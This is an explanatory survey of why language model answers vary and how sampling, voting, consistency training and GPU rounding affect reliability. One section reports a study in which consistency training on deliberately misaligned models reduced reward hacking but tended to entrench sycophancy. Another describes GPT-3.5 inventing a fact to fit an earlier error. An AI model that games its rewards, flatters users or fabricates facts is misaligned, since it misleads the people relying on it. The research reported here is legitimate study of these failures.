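In a language model trained without dropout, the main source of noise is the random choice of tokens. Researchers can reduce its effect without retraining by taking a majority vote over several samples, but the model must then answer each question several times. Training for consistency is meant to make a single sample as reliable as the vote.

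Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models on relations between outputs instead of judging each output separately. They use a function φ that is 0 when two answers are consistent and −1 when they are not, and add its average to the usual training objective, which they keep to rule out trivial solutions. Most of their examples compare answers to related questions, such as the same question with and without a user's opinion. But if the two questions are identical, the average of φ is minus the probability that two samples disagree, so raising that average increases tolerance.

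Several methods leave out the usual objective because they are meant for problems without known answers. One version, which *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes, samples N solutions and calculates the share p̂(y) that end in each answer y. The reward is

$$\sum_y \hat p(y)\,\ln \hat p(y)$$

which is minus the entropy of the answers. Ten identical answers score 0, and an eight-to-two split scores −0.50. Only the final answers count, so the reasoning can vary from sample to sample.

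*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate method on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three copies of a model each solved a problem, read one another's reasoning and answered again. The researchers then trained the model on the results, without telling it which answers were correct. They measured consistency as the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. Their stated goal was to keep this share high even at high temperatures, which amounts to training the model to tolerate its own noise.

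The results depended heavily on how the majority's solutions were used in training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 8B originally solved 57.9%. Training it to imitate the majority's solutions lowered this to 42.1%, while training it to prefer them over the minority's raised it to 77.4%. The paper reports that consistency on GSM8K rose by up to 27.6%. Accuracy also rose by about 20 points in two of the four models, so much of the new agreement was probably on correct answers.

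Part of the improvement may come from models learning to finish their answers within the 256-token limit the researchers set. The smallest model originally scored 5% on a multiple-choice test, which is worse than guessing. But the researchers report that the gains persisted without the limit.

### The early favorite usually wins

A longer study suggests that such gains may not last. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyzed reinforcement learning in which a sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, one full round of optimization would raise it to

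$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but as long as the same answer keeps winning, its probability approaches 100%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

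In theory, this produces the kind of tolerance a user might want. He and colleagues show that the solutions leading to the favored answer keep their relative probabilities, so the wording could still vary while the answer stays fixed.

Their main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority rewards raised accuracy as much as rewards based on the correct answers, or slightly more. Then accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Rewards based on token probabilities instead of answers also failed. A reward for high total probability made solutions too short, because every extra token lowers the total, and two rewards for low entropy led to repetitive text.

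To see whether training corrected mistakes, He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding it for solutions to which it assigned high probability. On 22 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether its greedy answer was right. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Training on problems the model usually got wrong could still improve its answers to other problems, and very small training sets did not cause the general collapse. He and colleagues therefore see some use for these rewards when adapting a model to a small set of problems.

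*Co-RL* (2026) describes the same process for a question with two possible answers. If the correct answer has probability p, training on the model's own votes increases p when it is above one half and decreases it when it is below, so a model that is right 45% of the time tends towards always being wrong. Taking the votes from a second model can avoid this if that model is usually right on the question, but can mislead the first model if the second model is usually wrong.

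Chance also affects the result because each round uses a limited number of samples. With p = 0.45 and seven samples, the correct answer wins the first vote about 39% of the time. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) studies how such early results lock in, and finds that the outcome is random even when each update is small. Two copies of the same model, trained separately, could therefore settle on different answers. Each copy would answer highly consistently, but some of the original randomness would have become a difference between training runs.

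### Fewer alternatives and less warning

Many of these methods use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each sample by subtracting its group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a share v of the samples give the majority answer, each of them scores √((1 − v)/v) and each dissenter scores −√(v/(1 − v)). The penalty for dissenting therefore grows as training concentrates the model on one answer. At an even split the scores are 1 and −1, but when 31 of 32 samples agree, they are 0.18 and −5.6. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this growing penalty as a reason for the loss of variety.

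A bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found that a fixed bonus worked when added before GRPO's division, but not after. A likely reason is that the division enlarges the penalty on a single answer that differs from the rest, and a bonus added later is too small to offset it. The bonus raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1, the accuracy of a single sample.

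An example shows why the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.05, and the wrong answers to the second problem are nearly always the same. Training on its own majority makes the model always right on the first and always wrong on the second:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one sample | 32.5% | 50% |
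| Average pass@32 | 90% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 | 1 |

Single answers improve on average, but a programmer who can test 32 candidates no longer finds a correct solution to a problem where 32 candidates previously included one about 81% of the time.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also suffers if confidence is measured by agreement between samples. Suppose that on each of many questions, a model's most common answer makes up 60% of the samples, and that these answers are right 60% of the time. If training raises each answer's share to 100% without changing which answer is most common, measured confidence rises to 100% while accuracy stays at 60%. Users can then no longer treat disagreement between samples as a warning.

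*ConsistRM* (2026) provides related evidence from models trained to judge other models' answers. Adding a reward for token-level confidence lowered performance, which the paper attributes to overconfident errors and increasingly similar outputs. The paper's own reward, based on the consistency of the judge's written critiques, improved results, so the effect depends on which kind of agreement is rewarded.

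### Unwanted habits can become consistent too

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. This training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It also usually reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice leads to broader harmful behavior. But it tended to increase sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

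The paper suggests that a habit is more likely to survive if it is stable across the variations that the training compares. If a model confirms a user's wrong sum in nearly every sample, selecting for agreement between samples does not discourage this. Follow-up tests complicate this explanation, because training the models on their own outputs without selecting for agreement accounted for much of the reduction in the other bad behaviors. Some of the seven methods also compare different prompts or answer formats, so the results concern consistency in general more than tolerance of sampling noise.

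### Consistency as a by-product of correct rewards

Reinforcement learning can increase consistency without rewarding it. A model rewarded only for correct answers does best by being correct every time, which also makes it perfectly consistent. In the experiment by He and colleagues, training on known answers also made the model's outputs less varied, though more slowly than training on majority votes.

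If one sample in 32 solves a hard problem, rewarding the majority answer discourages that solution, while rewarding correct answers reinforces it. For problems without known answers, developers can sometimes use another check, such as running a program against tests. *JURY-RL* chooses an answer by a vote among the samples, then uses a formal proof to decide whether to reward it. He et al. found early signs that external checks of this kind avoid the collapse.

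For agents, the closest evidence is Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of performance before and after additional training. The main gain was reliability on tasks the model could already solve sometimes. Milletarì and Kundu recommend using the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign that such training may help, since the gap reflects solutions the model can find but does not find reliably. They add that pass@k measures only the current model and is not an upper limit on what training can achieve.

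Majority rewards are harder to apply to agents. As He and colleagues note, these rewards need a final answer that software can extract and compare, which mathematics problems have but many general tasks lack. Two agents might both resolve a customer's complaint, one with a refund and the other with a replacement, but a vote on their actions would count that as disagreement.

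## How far do answers vary when a model samples its words, and what does sampling gain?

Consistency training aims to reduce the variation that comes from sampling words. How much variation there is depends first on the temperature. Take again three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the chance that two independent draws pick the same token is the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$0.67^2+0.24^2+0.09^2\approx 0.51$$

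At temperature 0.5 the two draws agree 77% of the time, and at temperature 2 only 39% of the time.

A text is a long series of such draws, so small chances of disagreement add up. If two draws agreed 99% of the time at every token, two 200-token answers would be identical only 13% of the time. Real models are often certain of the next token and sometimes very unsure. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven small models solve mathematics problems at their developers' recommended settings. The models chose something other than the most probable token at 2.5% to 4.8% of positions, or roughly 8 to 14 times in a 300-token solution.

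### New wording in almost every run

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The study used two small models, GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's servers and Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The prompts ranged from a request for a haiku about rain to one for advice on starting a vegetable garden, and each model answered each prompt 20 or 30 times.

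At temperature 0.7, the number of distinct texts was 98.7% of the number of runs for both models, compared with 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama at temperature zero. Nicholson also measured word overlap, the number of words that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. At 0.7, this averaged 0.52 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for Llama. Rewording the prompts at temperature zero had a smaller effect, raising the share of distinct texts to 57% for GPT-4o mini and 27% for Llama.

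Nicholson acknowledges that these figures describe wording, not meaning. Two good haikus about rain may share hardly any words, yet either would satisfy a user who asked for one. The share of distinct texts can also be a poor estimate of the chance that a second request gives a new answer, though the paper uses it as an approximation. If 15 runs give one text and 15 give another, the share is 2/30, or 7%, but two runs picked at random differ about half the time. It is also puzzling that Nicholson fixed Llama's random seeds across runs, since this should have made most of the draws at 0.7 repeat. Perhaps each run had its own fixed seed.

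Sampling can matter much less when the task leaves little freedom. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked students' physics answers at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Its average fractional error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 without a model solution to compare against, and between 0.110 and 0.112 with one. These are averages, so individual marks could still have varied.

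### Which words change the answer?

To find out which draws matter, researchers stop a text at a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and count the final answers. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5, by now an old model:

1. The model wrote one answer by greedy decoding.
2. At every position, the researchers took up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each.
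3. Another model extracted the final answer from every continuation.
4. A statistical test looked for positions where the mix of final answers changed suddenly.

In one question in the study, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer. Then GPT-3.5 wrote that the actress was Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and nearly all the continuations from there ended with the wrong name. In its later reasoning, GPT-3.5 relied on this mistake and made up another fact to fit it.

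Bigelow and colleagues found at least one sudden change in 27% to 43% of answers to mathematics and knowledge questions. The share was 63% when the model had to join the last letters of four names, 7% for short stories with a choice of two endings, and 0% for simple questions about coin flips. The method needs about a million tokens per answer, so each percentage comes from only about 30 questions.

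Some of the decisive tokens, such as an opening bracket, looked unimportant. An example in *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) suggests why such tokens can matter. In a problem about a birthday party, a small Llama model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and its solution left out the host. When the researchers made common tokens less likely, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and then counted the host. The comma was not false information, but it ended the phrase before the model had mentioned everyone.

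Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a model could write a whole answer without sampling a token that greatly changed the likely outcome. The average was only 13% to 33%, depending on the task. These figures may be too low because the researchers sampled continuations according to their probability and then weighted them by their probability again. Long texts differ enormously in probability, so a few of the 30 continuations could dominate each estimate and make it change sharply from one token to the next. The estimate for the coin-flip task was 20%, even though the other test found no sudden changes there.

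Ko and colleagues generated 64 continuations from every token and weighted them equally. They call a token a "cliff" if the measured chance of a correct final answer drops by at least 0.18 when the model writes it, with a higher threshold where the estimates are noisier. Of 1,610 solutions, 358 contained a cliff. In one of them, Llama 3.1 8B was factoring 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged, and from there most continuations got the final sum wrong. The researchers then had the model retry failed solutions that contained a cliff, using new samples. On one set of school problems, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 60% of the time when it restarted just before the cliff token and 23% when it restarted just after.

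Not all these cliffs can be real, though. The chance of success before a token is an average over all the tokens the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. If the token it did write had probability q, the others can contribute at most 1 − q to that average, so

$$P_{\text{before}}-P_{\text{after}}\le 1-q$$

A token that the model was almost certain to write can't lower the success rate much. If its probability was at least 99%, the true drop is at most 0.01. Yet between 9% and 48% of the cliff tokens, depending on the model, were that probable, so most of these must be false alarms. With 64 continuations and a true success rate of one half, the test would flag a token by chance once every few hundred tokens, and a long solution has that many. Ko and colleagues interpret the larger share of such cliffs in larger models as a shift from sampling errors to deterministic ones,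 but false alarms would be a simpler explanation. Their comparison of restarts is sounder because it used new continuations.

Most uncertain tokens are harmless. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is unsure whether to write "company" or "company's". A model can also recover from a bad draw later in the text. About a third of the solutions with a cliff still reached the right answer. In one, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16, then rose to 0.80 once the model wrote "But wait" and checked its arithmetic.

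Experiments with whole sentences show the same resilience. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that when researchers removed a sentence from a model's reasoning, its idea often reappeared later. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that resampling a sentence of calculation usually produced another calculation, while resampling a sentence that set out a plan more often produced something of a different kind. Chance therefore seems to affect the choice of a plan more than its execution.

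A solution may have no single moment that decides whether it succeeds. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) restarted models from points where the outcome was still in doubt. About a third of those points had success rates between 0.3 and 0.6 over eight attempts each, so the text up to there had not settled whether the solution would succeed or fail.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, so random sampling has many more chances to change the answer. Users often can't lower the temperature of these models. *Wrong and More Confident* found that an OpenAI reasoning model ignored the setting, as DeepSeek's R1 does. In such cases, users can only see how much the answers vary by repeating the question.

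For *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models 30 times each on six tasks, including science problems, programming and sonnets. On questions that require combining several facts, OpenAI's o4-mini outscored Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so a single run of each model would not show o4-mini ahead about one time in eight. In a separate test of different prompting methods, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 did not narrow the range of scores, so sampling is not the only cause of the variation.

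The researchers also divided the variation in individual results among its sources. Differences between tasks, models and questions accounted for most of it. "Repeat effects", which raise or lower a whole run at once, accounted for only 0.6%. The researchers describe the remaining 26.7% as unexplained by anything they could observe, but it is mainly variation between runs on the same question, because they had already removed each model's average result on each question. This is the within-task variance w from the benchmark formula, and the Devstral-2 coding agent's scores also suggested a share of about a quarter.

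Reasoning also narrows the range of answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answer each of 1,171 problems eight times with reasoning and eight times without. The weights are the same in both modes, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it.

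Some of that narrowing happened because the model was right more often. To exclude this effect, Althoubi compared only wrong answers. Two wrong answers to the same mathematics problem were identical 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. It also rose when the comparison was limited to problems on which both modes made at least two errors, in all nine combinations that had enough such problems, so the result does not depend on the two modes failing at different problems.

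### Voting over samples

The simplest way to benefit from sampling is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that in the original experiments, taking the most common of 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Suppose there are two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority of five is right with probability

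$$0.6^5+5(0.6^4)(0.4)+10(0.6^3)(0.4^2)\approx 0.68$$

If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the same sum gives 0.32. The table also shows the chance that two separate votes on the same question give the same result.

| Samples per vote | Accuracy if one sample is right 60% of the time | Accuracy if one sample is right 40% of the time | Two votes agree (either case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
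| 5 | 68% | 32% | 57% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 96% |

Voting makes the answer more stable by the same amount whether the model's most common answer is right or wrong. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more votes than it does. So a model that is right 30% of the time would benefit from voting if its errors were scattered over many wrong answers.

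Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested majority voting over sampled answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models answered every question 64 times at temperature 0.7. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama 3 8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. For Qwen, the change on individual questions ranged from a loss of 47 percentage points to a gain of 66.

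Voting lowered accuracy on a high share of questions, which follows almost directly from the models' weakness. If the vote is right on 37% of questions, it is wrong on the other 63%, and accuracy falls on each of those unless every sample was already wrong. A model that gets 90% of questions right would lose accuracy on few of them. The result is mainly a reason not to use voting on questions that are too hard for the model.

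Strong models have little to gain for the opposite reason, since they already get most problems right. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that accuracy leveled off after a few samples and sometimes declined with more. In Althoubi's tests, which also included four other models, voting over eight samples added 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models on the 500 mathematics problems and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match, which makes voting less effective. But it also reduced the share of problems where most samples were wrong from 37% to 14%, averaged over the two Qwen3 models.

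Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples in which the model is more confident, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote, and weighting changed the result in only 1.5% of cases.

Bahuguna's measurements suggest a reason. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the letter it chose was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next option. By the time the model writes the letter, its reasoning has already determined the answer, so a sample that disagrees with the majority looks as confident as any other.

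### Finding one right answer among many

Voting discards a correct answer that appears only once. With a reliable check, such as a test suite or a checker for formal proofs, one success is enough, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a pass@20 of 88%. Repeated attempts help only because they differ; a fully deterministic model that failed the first time would fail the same way all 20 times.

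The restarts in *Cliff Tokens* show how much depends on where a new attempt begins. When the models resumed failed solutions just before the first cliff, at least one of 64 attempts succeeded for every solution, in every combination of model and benchmark that had any. This was almost inevitable, because a drop of 0.18 is possible only where the measured success rate was at least 0.18 to begin with, and at that rate the chance of 64 failures in a row is about three in a million. The restarts just after the cliff are more informative. The share of solutions with at least one success there ranged from 67% to 100%, so in the worst case, one token was enough to make all 64 attempts fail for a third of the solutions.

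In practice, finding the cliffs requires the right answer to compare against, and Ko and colleagues needed more than 4,000 hours of GPU time to find them. Starting again from the beginning is less efficient, but it discards any mistake in the text so far.

Without a reliable checker, most of the gain from sampling is lost. Althoubi found that on problems where fewer than half of eight samples were right, voting picked the correct answer about 10% of the time for reasoning models and 14% for the others. On multiple-choice questions, one success among many attempts proves very little, because blind guessing among four options has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. A rare unsafe answer also becomes likely to appear at least once if a model is sampled enough times.

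### Disagreement as a warning

Samples that contradict one another suggest that the model does not know the answer. Differences in wording have to be set aside first, and semantic entropy does this by grouping samples that mean the same. As *HalluScan* (2026) explains, a language model checks each pair of answers, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If a share p_k of the samples falls into group k, the semantic entropy is

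$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers a question about the capital of Canada with "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The answers fall into three groups by city, with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.04 nats. It would be 1.39 if all four named different cities and zero if all four named the same one. The capital is Ottawa, so all four answers are wrong, and a user would be right to treat high entropy as a warning here.

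Researchers often score such a warning by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect warning scores 1. Althoubi calculated the entropy over eight final answers, grouping them by exact match because all were numbers or option letters. Averaged over five benchmarks, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model. The entropy of the tokens in the answer was far less reliable, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks for a single model.

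The warning is weaker on hard multiple-choice questions, partly because of lucky guesses. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, got 38.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions right. If it knew the answers to 18.1% of them and guessed on the rest, a quarter of the guesses would be right. Those guesses would add 20.5 percentage points, more than half of its correct answers. Nothing in the model's outputs can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, and Althoubi calculates that no signal of this kind could score above 0.735 on these questions. Agreement between samples scored 0.605.

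*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that a model can answer such questions consistently and still be wrong. Participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from three GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 in total. The full model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Having GPT-4.1 mini write out its reasoning reduced the share of wrong answers at that level of agreement from 39% to 28%. Part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options rather than from knowledge. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but in a smaller repeat with a fixed version, GPT-4.1 was also more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini and no more accurate.

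Semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separated these consistent errors from the rest. According to Althoubi's summary, the study drew 15 samples per question, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46 on consistent ones. The second figure could hardly have been higher than 0.5, because the entropy is zero when all 15 samples mean the same, and no correct answer can have lower entropy than that. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many consistent ones, or more.

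A second model can sometimes expose an error that the first repeats across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that models often differ in which errors they repeat, and that a detector caught more of these errors when it also used a second model's activations. But in an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so a second model's answers are not fully independent of the first's.

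## Why do answers differ when sampling is switched off?

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but GPT-4o's wording still varied between runs on most of the puzzles that Atil and colleagues gave it at temperature zero. If the weights stay the same, the remaining cause is differences in rounding.

### The same numbers in a different order

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 23.4 and 23.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 1253.4, which it rounds to 1250, and then 1273.4, which it rounds to 1270. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8 and then the exact sum, 1276.8, which it rounds to 1280. Both procedures are carried out correctly, but the results differ by 10 because the first one rounds away part of each small number separately.

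Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight floating-point numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different sums, all extremely close to the true sum of zero.

A language model performs such sums constantly, because each activation is typically a sum of thousands of products. A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), divides this work among the processor's many cores. If there are enough sums to occupy every core, each core computes whole sums. Otherwise, the kernel avoids leaving cores idle by splitting each sum across several cores and adding up the partial results. In the three-digit example, a single core gets 1270, but if a second core adds the two small numbers, the total is 1280.

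### From a busy server to a different word

A popular explanation for varying answers is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Some kernels do work this way, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model's forward pass usually contains none of them. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. The forward pass therefore repeats exactly if the server processes exactly the same requests together. In practice it rarely does:

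1. The number of people using the server changes from moment to moment.
2. The server processes waiting requests together in a batch, so the batch size changes too.
3. The kernels choose how to divide up the sums according to the batch size, which changes the order of addition.
4. The logits come out slightly different.
5. If the two highest logits are nearly equal, the difference can reverse their order, and the model writes a different token.

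The documentation for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, *Deterministic Inference*, also names varying batch sizes as the main cause.

Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the third step by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. Mathematically, the other rows do not affect the first row's result, but one entry in it changed by 1,669. The change was larger than usual because each entry is the sum of 4,096 products, with magnitudes up to about a million, that mostly cancel out.

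The researchers then asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct. When the researchers used kernels that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

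The 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Two runs picked at random would therefore have matched less than 8% of the time.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, then again on a server receiving six requests per second. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

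### Sixteen bits and near ties

Rounding errors are larger when a computer stores fewer digits. Most language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Logits of 17.07 and 17.10 both round to 17.125, so a small lead becomes a tie. A logit of 17.05 rounds to 17, so a calculation error of 0.02 that raises it to 17.07 can move the stored value by 0.125.

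*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), is the main study of how number formats affect repeatability. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 or 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). The table shows how much results varied across these settings for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The length figure is the average of the standard deviations for each problem.

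| Format | Gap between neighbors (16 to 32) | 17.07 and 17.10 are stored as | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.125 | 17.125 and 17.125 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 0.016 | 17.063 and 17.094 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 (32-bit) | 0.000002 | 17.07 and 17.10, to about six decimals | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the first row as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, so the most extreme settings differed by more than that. The 9.15 points are also suspiciously large. If results on the 30 problems were independent of each other and across settings, the standard deviation would be at most 9.13 points, reached when the model had a one-half probability of solving each problem. An estimate from 12 settings is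 imprecise, so chance may have inflated it, or some settings may have lowered accuracy on many problems at once. The other reasoning model had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the two ordinary models had less than 2. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, where individual changes cancel out more, all four models had standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

An example in the paper shows the effect of a single bfloat16 step. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so it wrote "have". The ratio of the two probabilities in the first run is 1.133, which corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, and the gap in the second run is almost zero. The logits were probably one step apart in the first run and equal in the second.

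### How often a tie is close enough

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap g between the two highest logits and the shift Δ in that gap when the same model runs on a different type of GPU. The greedy choice can change only if the shift is larger than the gap.

At a typical position, the gap in their three small models was between 4 and 19, so the leading token was at least 50 times as probable as the runner-up. But at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, and for small gaps the chance of finding one below Δ was roughly proportional to Δ. If ρ is the constant of proportionality, the chance that two texts of L tokens differ is about

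$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,|\Delta|\right)^{L}$$

The formula includes a factor of one half because only a shift against the leading token can change the choice. In bfloat16 the median shift was 0.063, and ρ was around 0.1. The formula gives 61% for a 300-token answer and more than 99.9% for a 3,000-token chain of reasoning. In measurements across three types of GPU, at least one answer differed on 67% to 89% of school mathematics problems and 87% to 100% of AIME problems. Length alone can therefore explain much of why reasoning models vary more, though Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' top two tokens were often very close. Agents run at temperature zero have the same problem, often over even longer texts.

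More precise arithmetic makes Δ smaller but does not eliminate differences between answers. With 32-bit calculations, the median shift fell to between 0.00002 and 0.00004, and at most 0.51% of texts differed. Cooper and colleagues conclude that there is "no safe precision short of exactness", because the number of changed tokens falls in proportion to the noise, with no threshold below which changes stop.

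They also found that some apparent differences between GPUs came from changes in the prompt. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different inputs, which is a change in x rather than ξ. For up to 37.6% of the prompts, answers that would otherwise have matched across GPUs differed because of the date.

### Confident tokens

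*Beyond Reproducibility*, a January 2026 study of token probabilities, found that rounding hardly changes probabilities near 0 or 1, so some models should be affected less than others. The researchers ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs and one from Huawei. They put each test question into batches with other questions, repeated this 50 times, and compared the probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. Rounding shifted the logits by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, so the difference in how much the probabilities change comes from the softmax function. The results were much the same for all four models and GPUs, and for Google's Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

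The researchers infer that a model will be less affected if it is usually confident about the next token or gives short answers, but they did not compare how often such models change their answers. In greedy decoding, a token's own probability is also an imperfect guide to whether the choice of token will change. A token with a probability of 0.3 is safe if the next best has 0.1, because the logit gap is then 1.1.

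The token-probability study found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Both kept the batch size fixed within each comparison, but the token-probability study changed the other questions in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues changed the number of GPUs. This difference may explain the conflicting results.

Yuan and colleagues also report that results vary between settings when models sample at temperature 0.7, and they attribute most of this variation to rounding. On AIME, ordinary sampling could account for it. If the within-task variance is about 0.1, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of 1.4 points for an average over 16 runs of 30 problems, and 0.7 points for an average over 64 runs. The reported standard deviations for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 32-bit arithmetic were 1.2 and 0.7. With bfloat16, which rounds more coarsely,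 the standard deviation at 64 runs was lower, at 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with rounding as the main source of the variation.

### Fixing the order, and what it costs

Thinking Machines Lab made matrix multiplication batch-invariant by dividing the work the same way for every batch size. A request's result then does not depend on the rest of the batch, but the multiplication is about 20% slower.

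Attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens, is harder to make batch-invariant. With 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four parts of 250 to use four cores, and into a different number of parts under a different load. The batch-invariant version always splits them after every 256 tokens, giving three parts of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries stay in the same places under any load.

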